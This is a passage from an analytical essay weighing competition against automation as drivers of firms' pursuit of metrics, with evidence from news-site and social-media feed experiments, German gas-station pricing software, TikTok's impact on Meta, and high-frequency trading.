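The results for new readers support this. Without personal data, the algorithm had much the same task as the editors, predicting what people in general would click. If the editors had been giving up many clicks out of conscience or habit, the algorithm should have got many more clicks than they did. It got fewer, so most of its later advantage probably came from personalization.

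The 4% gain was also small for the site as a whole, because the fourth slot received only about 3% of clicks, so the direct gain was about 0.1% of the total. Aeppel's *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors* reports that Ananya Sen, one of the researchers, said the experiment didn't produce the 40% or 50% rise in engagement that some had predicted. But the algorithm predicted interest in categories rather than in particular articles, and it could choose only from the editor's 80 articles. The earlier calculation about picking the best of many options suggests that a feed that searches millions of posts has much more room to improve on an editor.

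Automation can pay for itself even when the gain is small. Claussen and colleagues estimate that if the whole homepage gained as much as the fourth slot, the site would earn about $18,000 more a month from advertising, while a data scientist would cost about $7,000. They also estimate that only about the 25 largest news sites in Germany had enough traffic to profit from automation. Automation may therefore benefit large publishers more than small ones, even if it makes little difference to how hard either pursues clicks.

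The algorithm also led readers to spread their clicks over fewer categories of news. This effect grew as they returned to the site, and it was larger for people whose reading was already narrow. It didn't require anyone at the site to intend it, because the algorithm's target was a click on the fourth slot, regardless of variety.

### Facebook's Trending list

In August 2016, Facebook dismissed the contractors who had edited its Trending list, a selection of popular news topics. A few months earlier, former contractors had alleged that the team suppressed conservative news. Within days of the dismissals, the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton.

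A search for popular items is likely to find hoaxes like this one, and an experienced news editor would probably have checked the story. But Facebook still had staff to confirm that each topic was connected to a real news event, and they let it through. One bad story can't show how often the editors would have made similar mistakes. The episode is also weak evidence about why firms automate to raise a metric, since Facebook automated at least partly in response to complaints about bias.

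### Ranked feeds and chronological feeds

Most experiments on social media compare a feed ranked by predicted engagement with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The chronological feed is also run by software rather than a human editor, and it ignores quality. If an account posts 40 times a day, its followers get all 40 posts, and nobody at the company decides that one is too cruel or too dull to show. The main human selection is the user's choice of accounts to follow.

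These experiments therefore measure what engagement ranking adds to a feed with very little selection. They probably overstate what ranking would add to a competent editor's selection, because the editor would also leave out the dullest posts.

In the best-known experiment, run during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. They published the results in 2023. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that Meta's 2020 experiments with such feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content users saw, but Guess and colleagues detected no effect on users' political attitudes or on polarization.

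Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for longer than others. *Bonsai* reports that in November 2021 this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

These large effects show roughly what a platform would lose if it gave up ranking while its rivals kept theirs. The loss might be smaller if every platform gave it up at once, because some of the time that users stop spending on Facebook presumably goes to other apps, and those apps would have become less engaging too. In terms of the two-platform game, the 20% combines hours that rivals would gain with hours that would go to sleep or television. Changing only one platform's feed can't separate the two, so it can't show how much of the incentive to rank comes from competition.

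### Engagement and what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people posts they wanted. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten the ranked feed would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

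The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| User wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

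If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed, but users would want it more than only about 52% of them. For political tweets, users preferred the chronological feed's selection to the ranked feed's. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. This looks like one of the signs of harder pursuit, since the feed gained engagement by showing people political posts they said they didn't want.

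Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets by choosing the ten that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed. This feed would be just as automated as Twitter's, so the difference came from the target, not the absence of a human editor. One drawback is that the third feed was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility toward the user's own side.

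The study measured feeds at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also couldn't measure how ranking had changed what people wrote. If writers had already learned that angry tweets do well, the chronological feed would have contained more anger than if Twitter had never ranked tweets, and the comparison would understate ranking's effect.

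### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Later in 2023, after Twitter had become X, another experiment tested the effects of switching users to the algorithmic feed and of switching them away from it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, before the experiment.

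Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised a survey-based measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of those who switched said they were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Among people who started with the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one lowered engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

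The difference may arise because the algorithm changes whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists, for example, and people keep seeing posts from accounts they followed through the algorithm, even in a chronological feed. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off would then underestimate the algorithm's effect. But people who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from people who accept the default.

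The content changed much more than the engagement did. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from entertainment accounts about 21% more often. Some of this may reflect the owner's preferences. The algorithmic feed also included posts from accounts that people didn't follow, so the experiment changed the supply of posts as well as their order.

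Ranking may not always raise engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed and finds that it reduces retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but that the switch increases engagement in about a third of the simulated months. This is only a simulation, but it is a reason to be cautious about experiments that last a few weeks.

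Each of these studies compares two feeds on a platform whose rivals stay the same, so it can't show whether ranking would have a different effect at a company with no rivals. A study of German gas stations comes closer to testing the effect of competition, because some stations had competitors nearby and others didn't.

### Pricing software at German gas stations

Software that sets gasoline prices became widely available in Germany around 2017. Its makers say it learns from past prices, sales and competitors' behavior, and keeps adjusting prices to maximize profit. German stations have had to report every price change to a government database since 2013, so the software has almost immediate access to nearby stations' prices.

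Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this database to study prices from 2016 to 2018. They couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three behaviors shifted suddenly within four weeks: how often it changed prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. This method identified 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017.

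Stations that adopt software may also have better managers, who might have raised profits anyway. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters probably doesn't base its support for new software on conditions in one town. This method would still mislead if those brands changed their pricing policies in other ways at the same time.

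The outcome was the margin, which is the retail price minus taxes and the wholesale cost. Stations without the software averaged a margin of about 8.3 cents per liter. The table shows how the margin changed in postal codes with one or two stations. The ranges are approximate 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Stations in the area | Stations using software | Change in margin (cents per liter) | Range |
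|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Two | One | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two | Both | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

Only the last row shows a clear effect. When both stations adopted, their average margin rose by 38%. Average prices rose by 4 cents per liter, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-liter tank.

The size of this increase is uncertain. The estimate depends on only about 100 areas in which both stations adopted, and an earlier draft by Assad and the same co-authors put it at 28%. The general pattern has held up better. The published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), also finds that margins rose only at stations with competitors, and that in areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, give the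 final estimates as about 15% for adopters on average and almost 40% where every station adopted.

### Stations with no competitor nearby

The first row of the table gives little support to the automation view's prediction that even firms with no rivals will pursue their metrics harder. If managers at these stations had been charging less than they could out of sympathy or lack of effort, the software should have raised profits. Average margins hardly changed, and the highest prices fell by 1.2 cents per liter, perhaps because managers had sometimes set prices too high to maximize profit.

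This differs from the apartment rents discussed earlier, where leasing agents apparently did hold back. A leasing agent knows the tenant who will have to pay more, while a gas station manager just changes the number on a sign. Human moderation may matter less where decision-makers never see the people they affect.

But the evidence against the prediction is not strong. The range for stations alone in their area runs up to 1.3 cents, so the software could have raised their margins by as much as the 0.9 cents that Assad and colleagues found for adopters with competitors. These stations may also have faced real competition, since drivers can easily cross into another postal code. Before adopting software, they had about the same margins as stations in two-station areas, although a real local monopoly should allow higher ones. Assad and colleagues got similar results when they defined a monopoly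 as a station with no rival within a kilometer, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because drivers can easily go that far too.

Margins also measure success rather than effort. The software did make prices adjust faster, which is another sign of harder pursuit. Stations whose frequency of price changes shifted went from about six changes a day to nine. Frequent repricing has since spread or intensified. ZEW's *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) reports that German stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day before a reform in 2026.

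### How faster pricing can weaken competition

Software made by profit-seeking firms can lead competitors to charge more without any agreement, probably because it responds to price cuts so quickly that undercutting a rival is pointless.

Suppose two stations each sell 100 liters an hour at a margin of 10 cents a liter, earning €10 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent a liter and takes 40 liters an hour in sales from the other, so it earns €12.60 an hour. When the rival matches the cut, both go back to selling 100 liters an hour and earn €9, and prices stay at that level for two hours before rising again.

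If the rival takes an hour to respond, the first station gains €2.60 and then loses €2, so the price cut is profitable. If the rival responds within five minutes, the first station gains only about 22 cents before losing €2. A manager or algorithm that has learned this will not cut the price.

In areas with two stations, the chance that one station would respond to the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points after both adopted the software. Quick responses to price rises showed no similar increase. Before adoption, the station that was usually more expensive had undercut the other on about 10% of days. This practically stopped once both had the software.

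Margins rose little in the first six months after both stations adopted the software, and most of the increase came after a year. If the software had simply been bad at competing, margins would probably have started high and fallen as it improved. The slow rise is more consistent with algorithms gradually learning that price cuts are unprofitable.

Assad and colleagues had no direct evidence that any company broke the law, and they didn't know which software each station used. If both stations in an area had the same software supplier, it might have coordinated their prices using data from both. Calder-Wang and Kim's tests suggested similar coordination among landlords who shared pricing software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), a study of batteries that trade in electricity markets, also argues that a shared supplier can cause competitors to act alike, though it says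 direct evidence on algorithmic collusion is still scarce.

### What this means for the two causes

The gas stations seem to show an interaction like the one in the earlier grid of pursuit scores. Software added about 0.3 cents to the margin of a station with no competitor, and 3.2 cents to the margins of two competing stations that both used it. These estimates imply that automation raised margins about ten times as much when stations had a competitor, but the first estimate is too uncertain for that ratio to be reliable.

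Stations' margins rose because automation weakened the competition that had been holding them down, not because competition pushed stations to try harder. This happened even though the number of stations in each area stayed the same. An experiment that keeps a firm's rivals the same can therefore fail to keep competition the same if those rivals are also automating.

This also limits what we can learn from the news experiment. It replaced one editor's choice at one site, and rival sites had little reason to respond. We can't tell from the 4% result whether personalizing the homepage of every large news site would have given readers less reason to switch between sites or made the sites compete harder for the same readers.

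Automating feeds probably doesn't soften competition the way automating gasoline prices does. A gas station can see a rival's price cut at once and match it exactly. A social media company may take weeks to notice that a rival has changed its ranking and months to respond, so the first to make its feed more engaging can gain users in the meantime. Companies would then still have an incentive to escalate after automating their feeds.

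People who interfere with software can also prevent it from softening competition. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which many participants chose to let an algorithm set their prices but repeatedly overrode its decisions, while other participants undercut its prices. This discouraged further use of the algorithm, and there was only limited evidence that the algorithm led to collusion. Human discretion kept prices down here because participants wanted to win customers, not because they felt sorry for them.

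The experiment may understate the danger, since firms would be more eager to use an algorithm they believed would raise everyone's profits. Overrides may also be rare at gas stations. Clark and Ershov report that, according to the pricing software's developers, a large majority of their customers let it set prices without human intervention.

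## How TikTok's arrival changed Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube already used software to choose posts when TikTok, a strong new competitor, began taking their users. Their response is some of the best evidence on what competition adds once a firm has automated. By contrast, most of the experiments on feeds and news sites changed the software at one company while its rivals carried on as before.

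TikTok launched in the United States in 2018. Users spend more than 70% of their time in the app on the For You page, where software predicts which short video each user will most want to see next, regardless of who made it. TikTok had 93 million monthly American users in September 2020 and more than 170 million by the start of 2025.

Meta copied TikTok's format by adding Reels, short videos from accounts the user doesn't follow, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. YouTube brought a similar feature, Shorts, to the United States in March 2021. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three products were almost indistinguishable by design.

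Much of the public evidence about this period comes from the FTC's monopoly case against Meta. Judge Boasberg wrote in his opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia that friends' posts had become a small part of Meta's apps by January 2025.

| In the United States | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share over two years | Down almost a quarter | Down more than a third |
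| Change in Reels' share of time over two years | More than doubled | More than tripled |

Working backward, friends' content still took up about 22% of people's time on Facebook in early 2023, and at least 10% on Instagram.

### The judge's six causes

Boasberg didn't attribute this change to TikTok alone. He listed six causes:

- Far more Americans had smartphones (35% in 2011, 91% in 2024), and they increasingly kept up with friends through texts and group chats.
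- Mobile data became faster and cheaper, so people could watch videos anywhere.
- Recommendation AI improved until it could search millions of videos for one that suited a particular user.
- Friend lists went stale. After a decade, many of a user's Facebook friends were people she no longer knew well.
- TikTok arrived and put enormous competitive pressure on Meta.
- People became less willing to post in public, which was partly a result of the other changes and also reinforced them.

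Meta sold ads both before and after its feeds changed, so advertising alone can't explain the timing of the change. It may still explain why Meta wanted people's time.

The list explains why the content of the feeds changed, not why Meta pursued engagement harder. Some of the decline in friends' posts would probably have happened anyway. In an internal presentation, Instagram employees attributed the decline to people posting less, which meant the app was running out of friends' posts to show. They thought the ranking software was an unlikely cause.

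The list also doesn't separate competition from automation. In Boasberg's account, smartphones, cheap data, better AI and dull friend lists created the conditions for an app like TikTok. TikTok then pushed Meta to use the same kind of AI much more widely. It makes little sense to ask how much of the result is due to competition and how much to automation, as with Lewontin's mortar and bricks.

The timing suggests technology mattered a lot. Reels' share of time on Instagram more than tripled between early 2023 and early 2025, although Meta had been worried about TikTok since 2019. Better recommendations may have driven the later growth, or Meta may have needed several years to build a good copy of TikTok.

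### Meta's estimates of the time it lost

Time per person on Instagram stopped growing before many Americans had TikTok. May (2025), in *Instagram ‘slowly dying’ as TikTok grew, Meta exec says*, reports testimony by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that it levelled off at 36 minutes in about mid-2018. That August, Mark Zuckerberg was also pressing Mosseri to help meet the quarter's financial expectations, partly by showing more ads, so Instagram's managers were already under pressure from investors.

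Two accounts of Meta's 2019 analysis give different figures for TikTok's effect. Boasberg wrote that Meta blamed TikTok for "almost a quarter" of Instagram's year-over-year loss of user time, citing an internal presentation. May's report of the testimony gives the share as 40%. Neither account explains the difference. The figures could come from different documents, countries or age groups, or from different months in a year when TikTok was growing quickly. The court's figure is probably safer to use because Boasberg cited a specific page of an exhibit.

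TikTok accounted for less than half of the loss on either figure. If the average user's time had fallen by two minutes a day, TikTok would have accounted for just under 30 seconds of that drop on the court's figure and 48 seconds on May's.

By 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4–7% and on Instagram by 4–5%. Among Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok, the estimated loss was 17–26%. The two Facebook estimates are consistent if about a quarter of Facebook's users had TikTok at the time. TikTok's American audience had grown by about 80% since September 2020, so Boasberg thought its current effect was probably closer to the higher range.

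Young adults adopted TikTok earliest, and their time on Meta's apps fell by 11% in 18 months. A document for Meta's board estimated that TikTok's growth would cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue.

Meta had a legal reason to emphasize competition once the FTC sued it in December 2020. But the 2019 analysis predates the lawsuit, and managers would have needed reasonably honest estimates to decide how much to spend on a response.

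### Experiments, outages and bans

John List, an economist who testified as an expert for Meta, ran an experiment to find out what people use instead of Facebook and Instagram. He recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, while a control group received a fixed weekly payment. The group paid to cut back reduced its use by about two-thirds.

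Of the other apps, YouTube received the largest share of the time they freed up. But YouTube is so popular that it would get much of anyone's spare time. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by the share of time the person spent on it before the payments began. If someone used to spend 10% of her time on YouTube but gave it 21% of the time she took from Facebook, its ratio would be 2.1. A ratio above 1 suggests that people treat the app as a substitute.

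| App | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Apart from the phone's web browser, no other app had a ratio much above 1. Boasberg considered this the best single piece of evidence about what people see as alternatives to Meta's apps. But the ratios don't measure how many of the freed hours went to sleep, work or television, which one would need to know to separate business stealing from growth in the total time people spend on apps.

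Sudden outages showed a similar pattern:

| Event | Duration | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 | 90 minutes | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| Meta outage, October 2021 | Several hours | Turned mostly to TikTok, then YouTube |
| TikTok shutdown in the US, January 2025 | About half a day | Used Instagram 58% or 72% more and Facebook 10% or 12% more, depending on the measurement |

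During the TikTok shutdown, teenagers doubled their time on Instagram. YouTube's analysts also looked at people who tried to open TikTok and, when it failed, opened another app within five minutes. These people spent the most time on Facebook, then Instagram, then YouTube.

TikTok's half-day shutdown was unusual, which makes it hard to generalize from. Some people may have opened Instagram to talk about the shutdown, which was major news, and others may have been filling time until TikTok came back.

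India provides a longer test because its government banned TikTok in June 2020 and kept the ban in place throughout the period List studied. He compared India with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of several other countries. He chose the weights so that the average matched India's use of Meta's apps before the ban. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the ban's effect.

Two weeks after the ban, Indians were spending over 20% more time on Facebook, while time in the synthetic control had fallen. After nine months, their time on Facebook was up more than 60%, compared with no change in the control, and their time on Instagram was up 150%, compared with about 25%. That put Instagram use at roughly twice the control's level.

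TikTok's absence may not explain all of that. India banned dozens of other Chinese apps on the same day, including some that also offered short videos, and Instagram launched Reels there about a week later. Facebook's gain in the first two weeks is probably the better estimate of the effect of TikTok's absence, because Facebook didn't have Reels yet.

### The FTC's appeal

Boasberg used this evidence to answer the legal question of whether TikTok and YouTube compete with Meta strongly enough to stop it from profiting by making its apps significantly worse. He concluded that they do and ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

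The FTC announced an appeal two months later (The Washington Times, 2026), challenging both the judge's view of the facts and his reading of the law. Observers expected this to be difficult, according to Koenig's *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (2026). Meta filed its response in August 2026, and the US Chamber of Commerce and others supported Meta (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). In early October the FTC was still urging the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

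An FTC win would lend some support to the market-power view, but it would not change the measurements of where people went when an app disappeared.

### What Meta gave up for Reels

A company under pressure from losing users doesn't necessarily pursue engagement harder. Meta could have accepted a smaller share of people's time, or tried to attract users with better privacy. If it did pursue engagement harder, its managers should have been willing to sacrifice more for it.

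The platforms gave up a lot of money to compete with TikTok. TikTok estimated that the shift to Reels, which carried fewer ads, would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. In 2024, Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels, roughly 2.5% of its advertising revenue that year.

Meta's software also gained more control over what users see. When a feed was mostly friends' posts, a user's choice of friends limited what the software could show her. Reels removed that limit, so predictions about her behavior now determine whose videos she sees as well as their order.

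Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users but withheld it from a control group. People with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram and opened it over 10% more often, so each visit was up to a third longer. They were also about 5% less likely to stop using the app. Mosseri testified that he had never seen a feature raise time spent by anything close to that. A similar test on Facebook had similar results.

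These results could mean that people love short videos, find them hard to stop watching, or both. The lower rate of quitting is mildly reassuring, since users who felt they were wasting their time might have been more likely to quit.

Whether a company with no rival would have launched Reels depends partly on how much it could earn from the ads. Suppose a user would spend 45 minutes a day on Instagram with Reels, 25 of them watching Reels. Without Reels, she would spend 30 minutes a day there if she also had TikTok, and 40 if TikTok didn't exist. An ordinary minute earns one unit of revenue, while a minute of Reels earns 0.6 because it carries fewer ads. Instagram would then earn 35 units a day from her with Reels, compared with 30 without Reels if she had TikTok and 40 if TikTok didn't exist. In this example, launching Reels increases revenue only if TikTok exists.

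Instagram earns 35 units with Reels. Without Reels, it would earn 30 if it faced TikTok and 40 if TikTok didn't exist, so it launches Reels only when it has a rival.

If a minute of Reels earned 0.9 units instead, Instagram would earn 42.5 with Reels and would launch it with or without competition. Competition therefore matters most while a more engaging format earns less than the one it replaces. Meta seems to have been in this position in the early years of Reels.

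### Whistleblowers on borderline content and staffing

Meta may also have sacrificed safety. In March 2026, the BBC reported accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders at Meta and TikTok, in an article that MyJoyOnline republished. A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC called Tim, had worked on reducing "borderline" content, meaning posts that are harmful but legal, such as conspiracy theories and misogyny. He said that senior management told his team to allow more of it to compete with TikTok, and that a senior vice-president made the decision.

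If Tim is right, this is close to a direct observation of competition weakening restraint. The team was already applying a limit through software, and someone with authority removed it because a rival was winning. But Tim also said managers explained the change by citing the falling share price and wanted another 2% or 3% of revenue for the next quarter, which supports the advertising view too. He is anonymous and was describing his superiors' motives secondhand.

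Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said the company launched Reels without sufficient safeguards. An internal study he shared found that bullying and harassment were 75% more common in comments on Reels than in comments on Instagram's main feed. Hate speech was 19% more common, and violence and incitement were 7% more common. Some of the difference may arise because strangers comment on each other's videos, which would make comments on Reels nastier even with good safeguards.

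A former senior employee said Meta assigned 700 people to expand Reels while refusing safety teams two child protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. Motyl added that safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to launch a protective feature, and that those teams had reason to refuse because toxic posts get more engagement.

Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims. It said it doesn't deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain, has strict policies to protect users, and has invested heavily in safety over the past decade.

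Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation software from 2020 to 2024, said competition also put pressure on TikTok, which updated its algorithm almost weekly to gain market share. He said he began to see more borderline videos after people had been watching for a while. Engineers paid little attention to what was in the videos, he said, because each one was just an ID number to them. They relied on a separate safety team to remove anything harmful.

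Ding's account supports the automation view fairly well. These engineers could make cruel videos more prominent without seeing any of them, whereas a newspaper editor who runs a cruel story has at least read it.

A member of TikTok's safety staff also showed the BBC cases in which complaints involving politicians had a higher priority than reports of harm to teenagers. He thought the company wanted to stay on good terms with governments to avoid regulation or a ban. That motive has little to do with engagement or Meta. TikTok called the claims fabricated and said separate teams handle child safety, so special procedures for other cases don't delay that work.

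In most of these accounts, some people were still exercising restraint and others overruled them. People, not software, decided to hire 700 people for Reels and to refuse two child-protection specialists. Automation increased the effect of such decisions, because one change to a limit on borderline posts could affect billions of users.

### Break reminders

Instagram's "Take a Break" tool suggests a ten-minute pause when someone has been using the app for a long time. At first, teenagers had to switch it on themselves, and only about two in every 1,000 did. In 2026, George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told a jury in Oakland, California, that colleagues had considered switching it on by default. Meta decided against this because it expected the change to hurt core metrics, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*.

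Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, said people feared a large decline, which several levels of managers would have had to explain to their superiors. This resembles the pressure that official targets put on hospital managers in England. In *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*, Ortutay (2026) also reports testimony from former engineering director Arturo Béjar that Meta consistently put profits ahead of safety.

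Mosseri testified that fewer teenagers had used the reminder than he had hoped and that he wished Meta had fixed it sooner (Michigan Public, 2026). He objected to the focus on a single feature when Instagram had launched many others for safety and wellbeing. Meta turned the reminder on by default for teenagers after it introduced separate teen accounts in 2024 (BNN Bloomberg, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*, 2026).

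That later change is hard to explain under the competition view, because TikTok was still a strong rival in 2024 when Meta accepted the default it had earlier rejected. One likely reason is legal pressure, since 29 states had sued the company in 2023. Competition may have discouraged restraint without preventing it.

The Oakland jury never reached a verdict on any of this. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

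### Sessions or time?

In a separate trial in Tennessee, Meta's witnesses disputed which metric the company pursues. Instagram's top data scientist said the goal was to increase teenagers' sessions, not their total time on the app, though he admitted that their time had been rising (Law360, *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). Another witness told jurors that Instagram's ads would be less lucrative if the app optimized for time (MLex, 2026).

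Boasberg, by contrast, had written that Meta's goal was to get people to spend as much time on its apps as possible. The Tennessee jury also saw internal chats among researchers that, according to MLex (2026), appeared to support the claim that Meta designed features to maximize time spent.

The goals of more sessions and more time spent can favor different designs. Someone who uses Instagram for 36 minutes a day could open it twice for 18 minutes each time, or six times for six minutes each. A company that wants more sessions has a reason to send more notifications, while one that wants more time has a reason to make each video lead into the next.

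The decision about break reminders fits poorly with the claim that only sessions matter. A ten-minute break shortens a session, but someone who comes back afterward starts a new one, so the reminder could even have increased the number of sessions. Meta's fear of a large decline suggests that its core metrics included time spent, or that managers expected many people not to come back that day.

Even if Meta does pursue sessions, someone at the company chose that target. According to MLex (2026), Tessa Lyons, a senior product executive at Instagram, told the Tennessee jury that Meta knew some teenagers were using the app more than they wanted to. She said it had responded by building tools to give teenagers and parents more control. So managers knew about the harm, unlike the managers in the earlier model of impulsive users.

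### Targets that came before TikTok

Companies were trying to increase the time people spent on their platforms long before TikTok arrived. In 2012, YouTube began to favor videos that people watched for longer over those that got more clicks. Its managers hoped watch time would be a better proxy than clicks, which had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. They also set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and met it.

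YouTube set its target six years before TikTok launched in the United States, so TikTok can't have caused it. Other competition might have, since YouTube was already competing with television and Facebook for people's time in the evening. People chose the target and then used software to reach it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation alone makes an organization care about a number.

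In January 2018, shortly before TikTok's launch, Zuckerberg told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. Three years later, Facebook was adding Reels. The company still sold ads, ranked posts with software and had the same chief executive, so the reversal is one of the better signs that TikTok made a difference.

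The evidence from Facebook in 2018 isn't conclusive, because the company was under heavy public criticism and wanted to be seen responding. It was also trying to increase comments and conversations between friends, which are themselves forms of engagement. Its managers may have changed which metric they pursued more than how hard they pursued it.

Meta also worried about competition from video before it worried about TikTok. One executive wrote that the 2018 YouTube outage confirmed the company's belief that YouTube was taking users' time from Facebook. According to Boasberg, the outage helped persuade Meta to invest billions in video.

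### A new rival and a better algorithm

TikTok gave Meta a new competitor and an example of better software at the same time, and either could have led Meta to build Reels. Even a monopolist could have learned from TikTok that people will watch strangers' videos if the recommendations are good enough, and it would have gained by copying the idea if the extra viewing was worth more than the cost.

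Snapchat can be roughly compared with TikTok, because it also competes with Meta but is much more centered on messages between friends. During the 2021 Meta outage, Snapchat gained less than a third as much use as TikTok did. Reels was still new, so people were mostly replacing feeds that showed them more of their friends than later ones did, and they still preferred TikTok's videos. TikTok was probably a dangerous rival largely because of its algorithm. If so, the effect of competition on Meta depended on automation at TikTok, and it may be impossible to measure the two separately.

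### India after the ban

India's ban on TikTok could in principle separate the effect of competing with TikTok from the effect of learning how well its format worked. After the ban, Meta still knew how well the format worked but no longer had to compete with TikTok in India. If fear of TikTok was the main reason Meta pushed engagement harder, it should have pushed less hard there after the ban.

Instagram and YouTube expanded into short video in India after the country banned TikTok. Instagram launched Reels there in July 2020, about a week after the ban and a month before the American launch. YouTube chose India for its first test of Shorts that September.

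This counts only moderately against the simplest version of the competition view. The ban left a huge number of people looking for a new app, and Indian companies soon competed for them with apps such as Moj and Josh. Competition for short-video viewers may therefore have increased for a while. Meta had also developed Reels for use in many countries, so adding another country cost relatively little. As in the two-platform game, even a company with no rivals may escalate to win time from sleep or television.

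Researchers could run a better test using settings that Meta could easily have changed for India alone, such as the number of notifications, the share of ads or the limits on borderline posts. They could compare how these settings changed after the ban in India and in countries that kept TikTok. If Meta loosened its limits on borderline posts elsewhere but not in India, that would be strong evidence for Tim's explanation. Researchers can't test this with the usage figures from the trial, because Indians would have spent more time on Meta's apps after losing TikTok even if Meta had changed nothing.

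## Trading firms and ad exchanges

The effects of competition and automation are easier to separate in financial markets than they were when TikTok arrived, because an exchange can change its rules overnight while the same firms keep trading with the same machines.

Trading also has a simpler target than a feed. Trading firms pursued profit when traders shouted orders across a floor, and they pursue it now with software. Automation can't have made them start caring about profit, so harder pursuit here mostly means trading faster and spending money to become faster.

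Automation has been good for investors on the whole. People handled most trades until the 1990s and early 2000s, and trading has clearly become cheaper since computers took over. The controversy is about how fast the computers trade.

### One stale quote

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy and sell, and earns the spread, the small gap between its two prices. Suppose one is offering to sell 200 shares at £10.00 when a related price jumps in Chicago, and everyone watching can see that the shares are now worth £10.01. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, while other firms try to buy before the cancellation arrives. If one of them succeeds, it gains £2 and the market maker loses £2. Profiting from public information by reacting to it first is called latency arbitrage, or sniping.

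Most exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If six firms are equally fast and one of them is the market maker that made the offer, whose message arrives first is random. On average, the market maker cancels in time once in six attempts and loses £2 in each of the other five. It has to recover these losses from ordinary customers. If it makes ten ordinary sales of 200 shares for every £2 loss, it must charge an extra 20p per sale, or 0.1p a share.

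Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that competition in latency arbitrage raised the speed a firm needed to capture a profit but didn't reduce the profit itself, as competition normally does when someone offers a slightly better deal. They studied gaps between the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and the price of a fund that tracks the same index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each one stayed about the same.

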